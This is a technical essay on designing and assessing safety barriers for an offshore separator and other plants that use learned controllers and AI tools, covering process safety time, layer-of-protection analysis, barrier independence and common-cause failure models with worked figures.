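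*Robustness*, in Sklet's sense, is the ability to resist accident loads and keep functioning during the accident. Machine-learning engineers use the word to mean the ability to give correct answers when the input is noisy or slightly altered. The camera needs both, because a fire heats its housing and smoke obscures its picture. Pai traces failures on abnormal inputs to an operational design domain defined too narrowly, and wants the failure probability to include abnormal and extreme inputs. That suits safety barriers, which have to work in abnormal conditions, but it covers only the abnormal inputs that somebody has thought of.

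According to Sklet, the *trigger* is not part of the barrier, but it is needed to understand how the barrier activates. It can be a deviation such as a gas release, the execution of an activity such as work that needs a permit, or a date in an inspection schedule. For the trip, the condition and its measurement are almost the same. For the camera, the requirement has to specify the fire itself, including its size and place. A requirement to start the deluge "when the network reports a fire" is circular, because the system would comply even if the network never reported a fire and the deluge never started.

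### Process safety time

How fast a barrier must respond depends on the process. The *process safety time* is the time from the start of a hazardous deviation to the hazardous event if nothing intervenes. The barrier must complete its response within that time, with some margin.

Suppose the separator normally runs at 70 bar, the alarm sounds at 75, the trip acts at 80, the relief valve opens at 90, and the owner assumes that the vessel could fail at 100. If the outlet valve slams shut at full inflow, the pressure might rise by half a bar a second. The process safety time is then 60 seconds. The pressure reaches 80 bar after 20 seconds. If the transmitter takes one second, the logic half a second and the valve 12 seconds, the inlet is closed after 33.5 seconds at about 87 bar, before the relief valve has to open. (Half a second is also Lundteigen's example of a response time for high-pressure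 trip software.)

A neural network that needs a tenth of a second to compute its output would hardly change this. Delays from sensing and confirmation are more likely to matter. Suppose a learned trip logic monitors the pressure for 30 seconds after the deviation begins, to distinguish a dangerous rise from one caused by a harmless slug of liquid. With the same transmitter and valve, the inlet closes after about 43 seconds. By then the pressure has passed 91 bar and the relief valve has already opened, even if the network classified the deviation correctly.

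The time available to respond also depends on the cause. If the wells deliver slightly more gas than the outlet can take, the pressure might rise by only half a bar a minute, which gives the operator ten minutes between the alarm and the trip. If the outlet valve slams shut, the operator has ten seconds. Nobody can diagnose the problem and cut the inflow in that time, so the alarm is a barrier only against the slow deviation.

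Aircraft have much tighter limits. Pai analyses a system that uses a camera and a neural network to detect No Entry signs during taxiing and warn the crew before they enter a restricted area. At the maximum taxiing speed of 30 knots, or 15.4 metres a second, an aircraft covers the available 85 metres in 5.5 seconds. The pilot needs three seconds to react, which takes 46 metres, and braking at six metres per second squared takes another 20. That leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for the camera and the network. The system bases its decision on 12 images, so by this arithmetic it has to process about ten a second.

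### Layer-of-protection analysis

Engineers still have to decide how reliable each barrier must be. A common method is *layer-of-protection analysis* (LOPA), which the US Center for Chemical Process Safety developed. It starts from the results of an earlier hazard study, and people who know the plant's design and operation fill in a table in a workshop. Lundteigen describes the steps:

1. Choose a hazardous event, here the failure of the separator under pressure.
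2. List the initiating events that could cause it, and estimate how often each occurs.
3. For each one, enter the probability that each barrier fails. A barrier that cannot help against that initiating event gets a 1.
4. Multiply along each row, which gives the frequency of the hazardous event from that cause.
5. Add up the rows and compare the total with the tolerable frequency.

The tolerable frequency comes from the company's risk acceptance criteria. The offshore industry often uses a limit of once in 10,000 years for the loss of a main safety function, such as the escape routes or the main support structure. The limit for a single event that could cause such a loss is typically at least ten times stricter. In this example, the separator's owner tolerates one failure of the vessel in a million years, or 10⁻⁶ a year.

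With the conventional pressure controller, the pressure rises high enough that the barriers have to act once every ten years. Assume that with the learned controller this happens once every two years. For simplicity, one row covers all causes.

| | Conventional controller | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| Demands per year | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Alarm and operator fail | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Trip fails | 0.005 | 0.005 |
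| Relief valve fails | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Vessel failures per year | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Tolerable frequency | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |

The conventional plant meets the target with a factor of two to spare. The plant with the learned controller misses it by a factor of 2.5, although nobody has touched a barrier. (Both results assume that the barriers are independent, so a shared transmitter would make them worse.)

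This calculation shows how good the learned controller has to be. The three barriers together let through five demands in a million, so the demand rate can be at most 0.2 a year, or one demand every five years. This limit can go into the controller's specification even though the controller is not a barrier. It also belongs in the trip's specification, where the assumed demand rate has to match the installed controller.

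If the controller can't meet that figure, the owner can strengthen the barriers. A trip with a PFD of 0.002 would bring the result down to exactly 10⁻⁶, leaving no margin for uncertainty in the inputs. The owner can also add a safety function. In Lundteigen's own separator example, the existing barriers allow an overpressure event once in 833 years, against a limit of once in 10,000. She adds an automatic function that opens valves to the flare, with a PFD of 0.05, and the interval grows to 16,667 years. The same function would take the separator considered here from 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ to about 1.3 × 10⁻⁷. However, she warns that there is not always room for another function and that it can add unwanted complexity.

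The table also favours the learned controller by giving full credit for the operator's response to the alarm on every demand. If the controller's typical mistake is to slam the outlet valve shut, the operator has only ten seconds to respond, so the entry for the alarm should be 1. The result is then 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ a year, 25 times the tolerable frequency. Workshop participants therefore need to know how the controller fails as well as how often, because how it fails can matter more.

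### Limits on credit

A supplier might offer to solve the problem by claiming better reliability, for example that its controller causes a demand only once in a hundred years. Markussen and colleagues describe two limits that the safety standards place on such claims.

If a function controls a safety-critical process and the supplier has not developed it to a safety integrity level (SIL) or something similar, the analyst must assume that it will develop a dangerous undetected fault more often than once in ten years. This fits the SIL scale for functions in continuous use, where SIL 1 allows a rate of up to just under 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour, or about one in 11 years. Claiming a lower rate for an ordinary controller would mean claiming SIL performance without the development work that SIL requires.

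The conventional controller's rate of 0.1 demands a year is therefore about the lowest its owner can claim. The same limit applies to a learned controller, even after five years without a recorded failure. If the evidence suggests a higher rate, the plant must use that rate instead. The owner can claim a lower rate only if the supplier develops the controller to a SIL or the owner relies on independent barriers.

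Lundteigen applies the same reasoning to the credit a control system can get for stopping a disturbance. If the disturbance started elsewhere, such as when the wells send too much gas, the analyst can enter a failure probability no lower than 0.1 for the pressure controller. If it started in the control system itself, the analyst enters 1, so a learned controller can't be credited with correcting its own mistakes.

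The other limit applies to barriers that a person has to activate. For these, the standards recommend a risk reduction factor of at most 10, according to Markussen and colleagues. The failure probability of 0.1 for the alarm and operator already corresponds to that maximum. Suppose the owner buys an AI advisory tool and the supplier shows that operators who use it fail only once in 50 alarms. Using 0.02 instead of 0.1 would lower the learned controller's result to 5 × 10⁻⁷ and appear to solve the problem. The limit rules this out because a person still has to activate the barrier.

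Both limits are crude and probably undervalue some good controllers and operators. But without an agreed way to calculate software failure rates, a fixed limit is easier to defend than a supplier's estimate.

### From a system target to a model's error rate

A target such as "at most 0.2 demands a year" or "a PFD of 0.01" applies to a whole function. The people who train a network need a target for the network itself, which can differ from the function's target by orders of magnitude. Pai works through the conversion from one to the other for the No Entry sign detector. Aviation, like IEC 61508, normally sets numerical failure targets only for hardware and relies on strict development rules for software, but Pai also sets a numerical target for the learned component.

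The analysis covers only the warning to the crew, not the system's automatic braking. Pilots still look for the signs themselves, so the loss of a warning counts as a minor failure, with a limit of one per thousand flight hours. An earlier safety assessment used a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine, to divide this limit among the parts. It set the allowance for missed signs at 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. An aircraft meets two such signs on an average flight, so the target is half that, 2 × 10⁻⁴, which means the system may miss a sign in at most one of 5,000 taxi operations.

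The network does not have to recognise the sign in every image. It examines 12 images, and ordinary code after the network confirms a sign if at least six of them contain a detection. The system therefore misses the sign only if the network fails on seven or more. If p is the probability of a miss in one image, and the misses are independent of each other, the binomial distribution gives

P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

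where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. This probability reaches the target at p ≈ 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin. A network that misses one image in ten is thus good enough for a system that may miss only one sign in 5,000.

At p = 0.1 the formula gives about 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the target. Raising the image error rate by a quarter, to 0.125, would quadruple the rate of missed signs and use up this margin. If a slower computer could process only six images in the available time, and the code required three detections, the same network would miss about 1.3 signs in a thousand, six times the target. Processing speed is therefore also a safety requirement.

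Pai also uses the gap between 0.1 and 0.124 to calculate how much data the developers need. The probability that the measured error rate differs from the true one by more than half the gap, 0.012, must be at most one in a thousand. By a standard statistical bound, this requires at least 26,393 independent samples from a representative distribution. Halving the permitted difference would quadruple the number of samples needed.

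The weak point is the assumption of independence, because the 12 images show the same sign from nearly the same angle within about a second. If low sun hides the sign in one image, it probably hides it in the next. In the worst case, the network recognises a sign in either all 12 images or none. With a miss rate of 0.1 per image, the system then misses one sign in ten, which is 500 times the target.

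Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent, but argues that the binomial model only serves to set the requirements and that developers must verify the component with realistic, correlated images. Pai also argues that the requirements meet the target "by construction", because random errors lie between perfect behaviour and consistent failure. That argument seems too strong, since a network can meet the image requirement and still fail as badly as in the worst case above. However, the requirements keep the original limit on missed signs alongside the limit on missed images. If a component meets only one of them in testing, the limit on missed signs has to take precedence.

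The derivation also leaves out false alarms, which Pai notes makes the requirements too optimistic. A network that reported a No Entry sign in every image would meet every requirement on misses, but pilots would soon ignore it. A complete specification also needs a maximum rate of false alarms, just as the trip has a maximum rate of needless shutdowns.

### Why accuracy is the wrong measure

Developers often report a model's *accuracy*, the share of all its answers that are correct. If 100 of the 10,000 images in a test set show a No Entry sign, a network that never reports a sign is 99% accurate but misses all 100 signs. The *false negative rate*, the share of images with a sign in which the network misses it, is the measure that matters for safety. In Pai's derivation, the overall error rate equals the false negative rate only because the analysis covers just the situations where a sign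 is present. The two rates can differ greatly on a test set that also includes images without signs.

The same problem arises with models that estimate a quantity. Suppose a learned model estimates the pressure in the separator and developers check it against 10,000 readings. The error is 0.1 bar in 9,990 of them. In the other ten, all taken above 80 bar, the estimate is 15 bar too low. The average error is only about 0.11 bar, but a trip that used the estimate would have missed most or all of the dangerous readings. The requirement should limit the probability that the estimate stays below 80 bar when the true pressure is above 80 bar.

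An average error rate also doesn't show how errors cluster. Two networks can each miss 10% of images, but if one misses about a tenth of the images of each sign and the other misses every image of one sign in ten, only the first is fit for use.

The requirement for the learned pressure controller should count episodes in which it drives the pressure to the level where a barrier has to act, and allow at most one in five years from all causes together. It should count episodes rather than wrong commands because the effect of errors depends on whether they cluster. If the controller sends one valve command a second, it sends about 31.5 million a year, so even if 99.9999% were correct, about 30 would be wrong. Most single errors would do nothing, because the pressure changes slowly and the next command corrects the valve. A run of wrong commands in the same direction, however, could take the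 vessel to the alarm limit.

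## Checking that barriers are independent

The failure frequencies calculated for the separator are right only if its barriers are independent. Norwegian rules make the company responsible for ensuring this independence. In *Follow-up of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025), a letter to operators and rig owners, the regulator Havtil repeats the rule that a plant with more than one barrier must have "sufficient independence" between them, and adds that the rule also applies when a barrier contains AI.

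The letter does not define "sufficient". Complete independence is impossible on a single platform, because all the barriers protect the same vessel and one fire can reach several of them. Ringstad and colleagues ask only that technical barriers be independent "as far as practicable". The owner therefore has to identify the dependencies before deciding which to accept.

### Finding what the barriers share

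The search can follow five steps:

1. List every cause that can create a demand, and every barrier that should respond to it. On the separator, the causes are an error by the learned controller, a jammed outlet valve and too much gas from the wells.
2. For each cause and barrier, write down what it uses in operation: sensors, hardware, networks, power, software and valves.
3. Write down where it came from: its data, training set, model, supplier and design tools, and the people who specified it and maintain it.
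4. Compare the lists and mark everything that appears more than once.
5. For each match, work out what would happen if the shared item failed or contained a mistake.

The entries have to name individual items. "Pressure transmitter" is too vague, because two displays in the control room may get their readings from the same instrument, so someone has to trace each signal back to its source. Step 3 needs particular care with learned components, because a plant drawing shows cables and valves but not the simulator the developers used to train them.

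The next table shows a possible result for the separator when the learned controller causes the demand. The details are illustrative.

| Item | Learned controller | Alarm and operator | Trip | Relief valve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure measurement | Transmitter A | Transmitter A | Transmitter B | None |
| Hardware and software | Control computer | Control computer | Separate logic unit | None |
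| Network | Control network | Control network | Own cables | None |
| Power | Supply 1 | Supply 1 | Supply 2 | None |
| Valve | Gas outlet valve | Inflow valves at the wells | Inlet shutdown valve | Relief valve |
| Training data | Simulator S | Simulator S, through an advisory tool | None | None |
| Learned model | Control network N | Advisory model M | None | None |
| Supplier | Company X | Company X | Company Y | Company Z |
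| Maintenance | Instrument crew | Instrument crew | Instrument crew | Mechanical crew |
| Design tool | Language model L | Language model L | Language model L | Conventional sizing program |
| Hazard study | Study H | Study H | Study H | Study H |

The alarm shares most of its entries with the controller, so it is the weakest barrier against the controller's errors. The trip has its own equipment, but the same crew calibrates both transmitters and could set the same wrong range on each. Even the relief valve, which has no electronics, depends on the hazard study. An engineer sized it for the largest inflow in that study, so if that figure is too low, the valve will open on time but release too little gas.

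A shared item that both causes a demand and disables a barrier needs attention first, because the barrier is unavailable when the plant needs it. A fault that disables two barriers does no harm until something else raises the pressure, and a proof test may reveal it before then.

The owner has to repeat the comparison for each cause, because the same alarm can be independent of one cause and not of another. If the outlet valve jams mechanically, for example, transmitter A still reads correctly and the alarm sounds.

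### Detecting the problem without the system that caused it

A working barrier can still go unused because nobody knows it is needed. Markussen and colleagues therefore argue that a barrier helps only if someone or something can detect the unsafe condition early enough to act, without relying on the system that caused it. They apply this to manual overrides, backup control functions and safety functions. Operational restrictions are an exception, because people who are already outside the danger zone need no warning.

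Markussen and colleagues give the example of a manual override that runs on the same hardware as the AI. The separator's operator, for instance, might take over from the learned controller by pressing an on-screen button whose software runs on the control computer. If that computer freezes, the outlet valve stays where it is and the button does nothing. They do not accept such an override as an independent barrier, whatever caused the unsafe condition.

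The override button is worth having, but the owner should not claim any risk reduction for it. The button would probably work if only the neural network were at fault. However, damaged hardware can keep running and produce errors that look like software errors, so the operator can't tell from a wrong valve movement whether the button still works.

Moving the button to separate hardware is not enough, because the operator still has to know when to press it. If the only pressure display gets its data from the control computer, a fault in that computer can make the pressure look normal when it is not. Markussen and colleagues warn that process measurements are not always independent information, because one software fault can affect both the controller and what the operator reads.

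Operators can sometimes compare an AI tool's result with that of a conventional program. This can expose a mistake in the model, but not a false reading that both programs use. Small deviations are hard for people to notice even when the data are good, so a plant that runs close to its limits should not rely on such comparisons.

### Why a trip usually passes, and when it does not

The separator's trip passes this test because it has its own transmitter and acts at 80 bar whatever the cause. Passing is enough only if the measured parameters describe the whole safe region. Liquid could fill the separator, flow out through the gas outlet and damage a compressor while the pressure stays at 70 bar. The trip would not act in that case, even though it is independent of the controller. A separate trip on high liquid level would protect against this hazard.

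Some hazards depend on a combination of measurements. Steel can become brittle when it is very cold. Suppose the vessel can hold 100 bar at its normal temperature but only 60 bar at −40 °C. If a rapid release of gas cools it to −40 °C and the learned controller brings the pressure back to 70 bar before the steel warms up, neither the pressure trip set at 80 bar nor a second trip set at −45 °C would act. The safety function needs a pressure limit that changes with temperature.

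The Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva, has many hazards of this kind. Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, argues that separate limits on a few variables cannot in general define safety there. For example, the accelerator's access system links access to the tunnel with the state of the machine, because people may enter only when the beam is off. Sakharov also argues that the path between two safe states can be unsafe. The cold separator, for example, is safe when cold at low pressure and when warm at 70 bar, but moving from the first state to the second is safe only if it warms up before the pressure rises.

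Each extra variable adds sensors and logic to the safety function. If the owner saves money by taking a temperature estimate from the control system instead, the trip will depend on the system it is supposed to protect against.

### What a shared pressure signal costs

Suppose transmitter A suddenly starts to read 12 bar too low. When the true pressure is 70 bar, it reads 58 bar, so the controller closes the outlet valve to raise the reading. The alarm should sound at 75 bar, but it uses the same reading and stays silent. When the true pressure reaches 80 bar, the trip closes the inlet valve while the operator's screen shows 68 bar. The operator may conclude that the trip acted for no reason.

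A conventional controller would make the same mistake, so this dependency has nothing to do with learning. Its effect on the risk calculation is easy to work out. Assume that the developers have improved the learned controller until it causes 0.1 demands a year, the same as the conventional one. With independent barriers, the vessel's failure frequency is then also the same, 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year. If the alarm uses the controller's pressure signal, it earns no credit and the analyst replaces the failure probability of 0.1 for the alarm and operator with 1:

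0.1 × 1 × 0.005 × 0.01 = 5 × 10⁻⁶ a year.

The frequency is now ten times higher and exceeds the tolerable 10⁻⁶ by a factor of five.

Entering a failure probability of 1 for the alarm and operator is pessimistic if the transmitter is the only shared item, because the alarm still sounds when the transmitter works and the network moves the valve the wrong way. Suppose a false reading causes one demand in five. The alarm and operator then fail in all of those cases and in a tenth of the others, or 28% overall, which gives a frequency of 1.4 × 10⁻⁶. To meet the target, false readings could cause at most about one demand in nine. An owner who expects one demand in ten years can hardly measure that share, so it is safer to give the alarm no credit unless a model of shared failures supports partial credit.

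In another design, the realistic value is 1. The controller's software may contain a learned filter that removes short pressure peaks, and the alarm may use the same filtered pressure. An error in the filter can then make the controller act on a wrong pressure value and keep the alarm from sounding, even though the transmitter is working correctly.

The obvious remedy is to give the alarm its own transmitter and a path to the control room that bypasses the control computer. If the alarm were connected to transmitter B instead, one false low reading could disable both the alarm and the trip.

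### Dependencies that AI adds

An advisory tool can link the cause of an event to the barrier against it, even when they share no wiring. Suppose an operator opens another well on the tool's advice. The inflow is too high, the pressure rises and the alarm sounds. The operator asks the tool what is wrong. The tool relies on the same mistaken estimate of the well's flow that led to its advice, and reports a harmless slug that will soon pass. The alarm worked, but the tool both caused the demand on the barrier and misled the operator who had to respond.

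The owner can break this connection with an alarm procedure that requires the operator to cut the inflow before consulting the tool. If operators need the tool to interpret the alarm, the analyst should give the alarm no credit against demands that the tool's advice causes.

The second case is a model that is both controller and monitor. The separator's network could output a warning score with each valve position to indicate unfamiliar input. Both outputs come from the same parameters, so if the network treats a liquid slug as an ordinary pressure change, it can output both the wrong valve position and a low warning score.

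Two networks trained on simulator S share a weakness if the simulator never produces slugs. Getting the second network from a different supplier does not help if that supplier uses the same simulator. A monitor based on a simple physical rule, such as a limit on how far the outlet valve may close at a given pressure, does not need training data, but it still needs a reliable pressure reading.

Dependencies can also come from maintenance software. If one model sets the test intervals for several valves, an error in it can leave faults hidden in all of them.

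### AI design tools as a shared cause

The hardest match to spot in the separator's table is the language model that the engineers used during design. Markussen and colleagues expect AI to help write specifications, code, test procedures and other documents. They think it could often improve quality, for instance by allowing more extensive testing, but they fear that suppliers will trust the tools too much and weaken human checks.

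Suppose the language model drafts the hazard study and leaves out liquid slugs. The engineers build the training simulator from that study, so the controller never learns to handle slugs. The model then uses the study to draft the control code, the trip logic and the test cases. A reviewer who compares these documents will find no discrepancy, because they all repeat the same omission.

The trip offers some protection because it responds to high pressure even if nobody predicted the cause, but it can still be too slow. Its transmitter, logic and valve take 13.5 seconds in total, which is fast enough if the pressure rises by half a bar a second, the rate assumed in the study. If a slug makes the pressure rise by two bar a second, it climbs another 27 bar after the trip point and could reach 107 bar, above the 100 bar at which the vessel may fail. The relief valve might not prevent this, since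 its designer used the same study.

The evidence for this kind of shared failure is indirect and comes from research on *N-version programming*, in which several programs written separately from one specification vote on the answer. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the idea with 27 programmers and found that their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 69 AI-generated programs, using different combinations of coding agent, model and programming language. The 48 programs that passed 200 acceptance tests were then run on a million random inputs.

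Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, whereas about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many of these failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Of the 17,296 possible groups, 11,844 had no failures at all. The other 5,452 must therefore have averaged about 416 failures, slightly more than the average single program, so a designer who picks one group cannot assume that it will get the average benefit.

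*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 language models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the average share of problems solved from 88% to 91%. This gain was only 44% of what independent failures would have allowed, and the figure fell below 30% when one model wrote all the programs. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the prompt. The researchers also inspected the code and found that programs with different patterns of failure often had the same underlying fault.

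These results suggest that asking the same model for a second version adds little independence, and that using a different model adds some. Neither experiment tested how often an AI tool would put related mistakes into a hazard study, a controller and a trip, which have different purposes and specifications, and there is little direct evidence on this.

Markussen and colleagues describe two options for generated code. Developers can check it as thoroughly as code written by a person, or they can qualify the tool that generates it and omit some of the checks. In 2024, Markussen and colleagues thought it would probably be impossible to qualify an AI tool for highly critical code. The trip logic should therefore get the full set of checks. If an AI tool also generates the tests, people have to check those tests too, or the developers have to qualify that tool.

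Checking all the code will not reveal a hazard that the hazard study left out. The study therefore needs reviewers who make their own list of causes from the plant's drawings and operating history before they read the generated list.

### Companies assess one AI system at a time

Someone has to look at all the systems together to find such connections. In *Weak risk management of AI in high-hazard industry*, an interview based on a 2025 conference paper, the regulator Havtil reports that companies often manage the risks of each AI system separately, without considering how the systems will work together in an environment with many people, teams and technologies. Ringstad and colleagues note that many assessment methods also tend to analyse each model in isolation.

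Havtil does not report how many companies it found doing this, and nobody had yet reported an AI incident to it. The finding is therefore a regulator's observation about practice, and no accident record shows how much harm the practice causes. The separator shows why it is still a serious concern. Three separate assessments could reach these conclusions:

- The learned controller is acceptable because the operator and the trip will respond if it fails.
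- The advisory tool is acceptable because the controller normally keeps the pressure in range and the trip acts if the operator makes a mistake.
- The valve monitor is acceptable because the trip seldom has to act.

The conclusion of each of the three cases relies on something that another AI system affects. The advisory tool influences the operator, the controller determines how often the trip has to act, and the monitor can influence how soon someone finds a fault in the trip's valve. An assessor who reads only one case has no reason to object to it.

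Havtil also found too little cooperation between safety specialists and AI developers. The dependency table needs input from both groups, because the developers know which data they used and the safety specialists know which barriers the risk analysis relies on.

### Strict separation or shared information

Koelemij (2026), in *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process*, argues for strict separation, in which AI may optimise the process and advise its operators but never also protect it. In his view, an AI system should not be able to change trip settings, alter shutdown logic or bypass a safety function. The article is an opinion piece without test data, written by a consultant with more than 45 years in process automation.

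His main reason is that an AI system can be wrong, or under an attacker's control, while it appears to work normally. It might move the operating pressure closer to the trip limit in small steps, each of which looks reasonable. A separate trip would still act at 80 bar. If the AI system could also raise the limit to 95 bar, the plant would lose that protection.

Separating systems also shortens the safety case, because every connection between them is another path to analyse. ATLAS, a large experiment at the Large Hadron Collider, has a safety system that can shut down equipment independently of routine detector control. Havtil notes that the Norwegian rules requiring such separation also cover fire and gas detection.

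Sharing information between layers can reveal faults that a separate layer cannot detect. The trip cannot check transmitter B, and the controller cannot check transmitter A. A program that compares the two readings could raise an alarm when they differ by more than two bar, which would catch the 12-bar error described above before the pressure had risen far. Sakharov's view of safety as a property of the machine's combined state also supports sharing information, although he does not discuss learned controllers. Detecting hazards that depend on several systems requires information from all of them. The Synergistic Simplex design applies this idea by having a learned layer and a verified safety layer exchange information.

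The two positions can be reconciled, because the direction and use of the information matter more than whether the layers are connected. The trip can send its pressure reading to the control system through a one-way link, so that a fault in the control system cannot reach the trip. The trip could also accept a request from the controller to close the inlet valve, as long as it ignores any request to keep the valve open. A faulty controller could then cause needless shutdowns, but it could not stop the trip from closing the valve when necessary.

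This rule only works where shutdown is safe. On a drilling rig that uses thrusters to hold its position, a false request to stop them can be as dangerous as a missed one, so neither layer's request can take priority automatically. The designers have to show how the system will decide which request is right.

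## Estimating common-cause failure

Once the owner knows what two barriers share, the risk calculation needs a number for it. The simplest model splits the demands into two groups. On a fraction q_cc of demands, a shared cause disables both barriers. On the rest, the barriers fail independently of each other, with probabilities q₁ and q₂. The probability that both fail is then

q = q_cc + (1 − q_cc) · q₁ · q₂

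Assume that the separator has its conventional controller and that the owner has given the alarm its own transmitter. The alarm and operator fail with probability 0.1 and the trip with probability 0.005, so without a shared cause both fail on 0.0005 of demands. Now suppose that on one demand in a thousand a shared cause disables both, perhaps because the instrument crew set the same wrong range on both transmitters. Then

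q = 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.1 × 0.005 ≈ 0.0015

With 0.1 demands a year and a relief valve that fails once in 100 demands, the vessel fails 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ times a year. That is three times the figure for independent barriers and above the tolerable 10⁻⁶. (Strictly, q₁ and q₂ exclude the shared cause. If the two failure probabilities already include it, q is about 0.0014.)

A better trip would hardly help, because even one that never failed by itself would leave q at 0.001 and the accident frequency at exactly 10⁻⁶. To meet the target with the existing barriers, the owner has to keep q_cc at or below about 0.0005, or one demand in 2,000. With one demand every ten years, nobody can measure a probability that low in service, so the estimate has to come from a model, other plants or judgement.

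### The beta-factor model

For redundant hardware, engineers usually express the common-cause part as a share of all failures, called beta (β). Suppose the separator's trip consists of two identical channels, each with its own transmitter, logic and valve, and either can stop the inflow. Each channel develops dangerous faults that stay hidden until the next proof test, at a rate λ of 5 × 10⁻⁷ an hour. The owner tests both channels once a year, so the test interval τ is 8,760 hours. If a share β of the faults hits both channels at once, the function's PFD has two parts:

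- independent failures: ((1 − β) · λ · τ)² / 3
- common-cause failures: β · λ · τ / 2

The divisors come from averaging over the test interval. The chance that one channel has a hidden fault grows steadily from zero to about λτ, so its average is half that. The chance that both channels have separate faults grows with the square of time, so its average is a third of its final value.

With β = 0.05, the independent part of the PFD is about 6 × 10⁻⁶ and the common-cause part is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. Common causes account for about 95% of the PFD, although they cause only 5% of the faults in each channel. A single channel would have a PFD of about 0.0022. Adding the second channel reduces this by a factor of 19, but the reduction would be a factor of about 340 if the channels were fully independent. In this basic model, a third identical channel would not reduce the common-cause part.

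The result depends almost entirely on β, since doubling β nearly doubles the PFD. Some values of β come from maintenance records, in which analysts count how often one cause disabled several similar devices. Such events are rare, so a plant seldom has enough of them to calculate its own β. Engineers therefore usually estimate β by structured judgement, often with a checklist such as the one in Part 6 of IEC 61508. They score the installation on factors such as physical separation, differences in technology and maintenance practice, and convert the score to a β, typically between 1% and 10% for sensors and valves. Lundteigen notes that Part 6 is only guidance and that a company can use another suitable method instead.

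### Why beta does not suit learned channels

The beta-factor model describes faults that appear at random and remain until a test reveals them. A trained network's errors are systematic, so they have no failure rate λ or test interval τ, and more frequent proof tests would not reduce them.

If both channels run copies of the same network and receive the same readings, every error of the network is a common-cause failure, so β is 1. If they run different networks, the overlap between their errors depends on the inputs. The networks might share no errors at steady flow but nearly all their errors during slugs. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) objected to an earlier model of redundant software because they doubted that one correlation factor could describe joint failures whose probability varies from input to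 input.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

The best-known evidence comes from conventional programs. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, to write the same program from one specification. The program, for an imaginary anti-missile system, read simulated radar echoes, checked 15 conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor.

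The students had instructions not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that a common set would not filter out common mistakes. The experimenters then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared 241 results per case with those of a well-tested reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened in only about 126 cases. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

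One of the Virginia programs failed 71 times, and two of the Irvine programs also failed in all 71 of those cases. One of those Irvine programs failed in only 0.04% of cases overall, so multiplying its failure rate by the Virginia program's would have predicted almost no shared failures.

The experimenters found 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact mathematics but not at limited numerical precision. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, tested for an angle of zero but forgot that 180 degrees also makes a line. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program failed in all 37 cases where the second did. Knight and Leveson attribute these errors to misunderstandings of numerical analysis and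 geometry, not to the specification.

The programs had at most 1,004 lines and all performed the same task, so Knight and Leveson leave open whether the result extends to other software. The 2026 repetition with coding agents suggests that it does, although joint failures there were about four times the expected number rather than ten.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, report that if three of the 27 programs voted on each answer, the average group was still about ten times as reliable as the average single program. Some groups, however, were considerably less reliable than some single programs, so the average is a poor guide to the reliability of the one group an owner installs.

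### Difficulty that varies between demands

Eckhardt and Lee explain why programs fail together even if their developers never communicate. Their model uses a function θ(x), which later authors call the *difficulty function*. It is the probability that a program fails on demand x when the program is picked at random from all those that developers might write for the task.

Two teams working separately amount to two independent picks. On a given demand x, both programs therefore fail with probability θ(x)². Nobody knows which demand will come next, so the reliability of the pair depends on the average over all demands, which statisticians write as E:

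P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The term (E[θ])² is the product of the two programs' failure probabilities. Var(θ) is the variance of the difficulty, which is zero if all demands are equally difficult and positive otherwise. When difficulty varies, multiplying the two probabilities therefore underestimates the probability that both programs fail. If one program fails on a demand, that demand is probably difficult, so the other program is more likely to fail on it too.

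The same reasoning applies to networks. Suppose two suppliers separately develop cameras that recognise gas fires. For any fire by day, one in a thousand such networks would miss it, and for any fire at night, one in ten would. The results depend on how many fires start at night:

| Fires at night | One camera misses | Both miss, by multiplication | Both miss, by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0505 | 0.0026 | 0.0050 |
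| 10% | 0.0109 | 0.00012 | 0.0010 |

Multiplying the cameras' individual failure probabilities gives a result that is wrong by a factor of two in one case and more than eight in the other, although the cameras are the same in both. A correction factor from one site could therefore be badly wrong at another.

The error grows when nearly all demands are easy. Littlewood and colleagues construct an example with five possible demands, one of which every program handles correctly and which makes up 99% of what the system receives. The average program fails on 0.0058 of demands, so multiplying the failure rates of two programs gives a prediction that both fail on 0.000034. The true figure is 0.0037, about 110 times higher, so the second program prevents only about a third of the failures. Safety functions may well resemble this example, because developers remove errors on common demands first.

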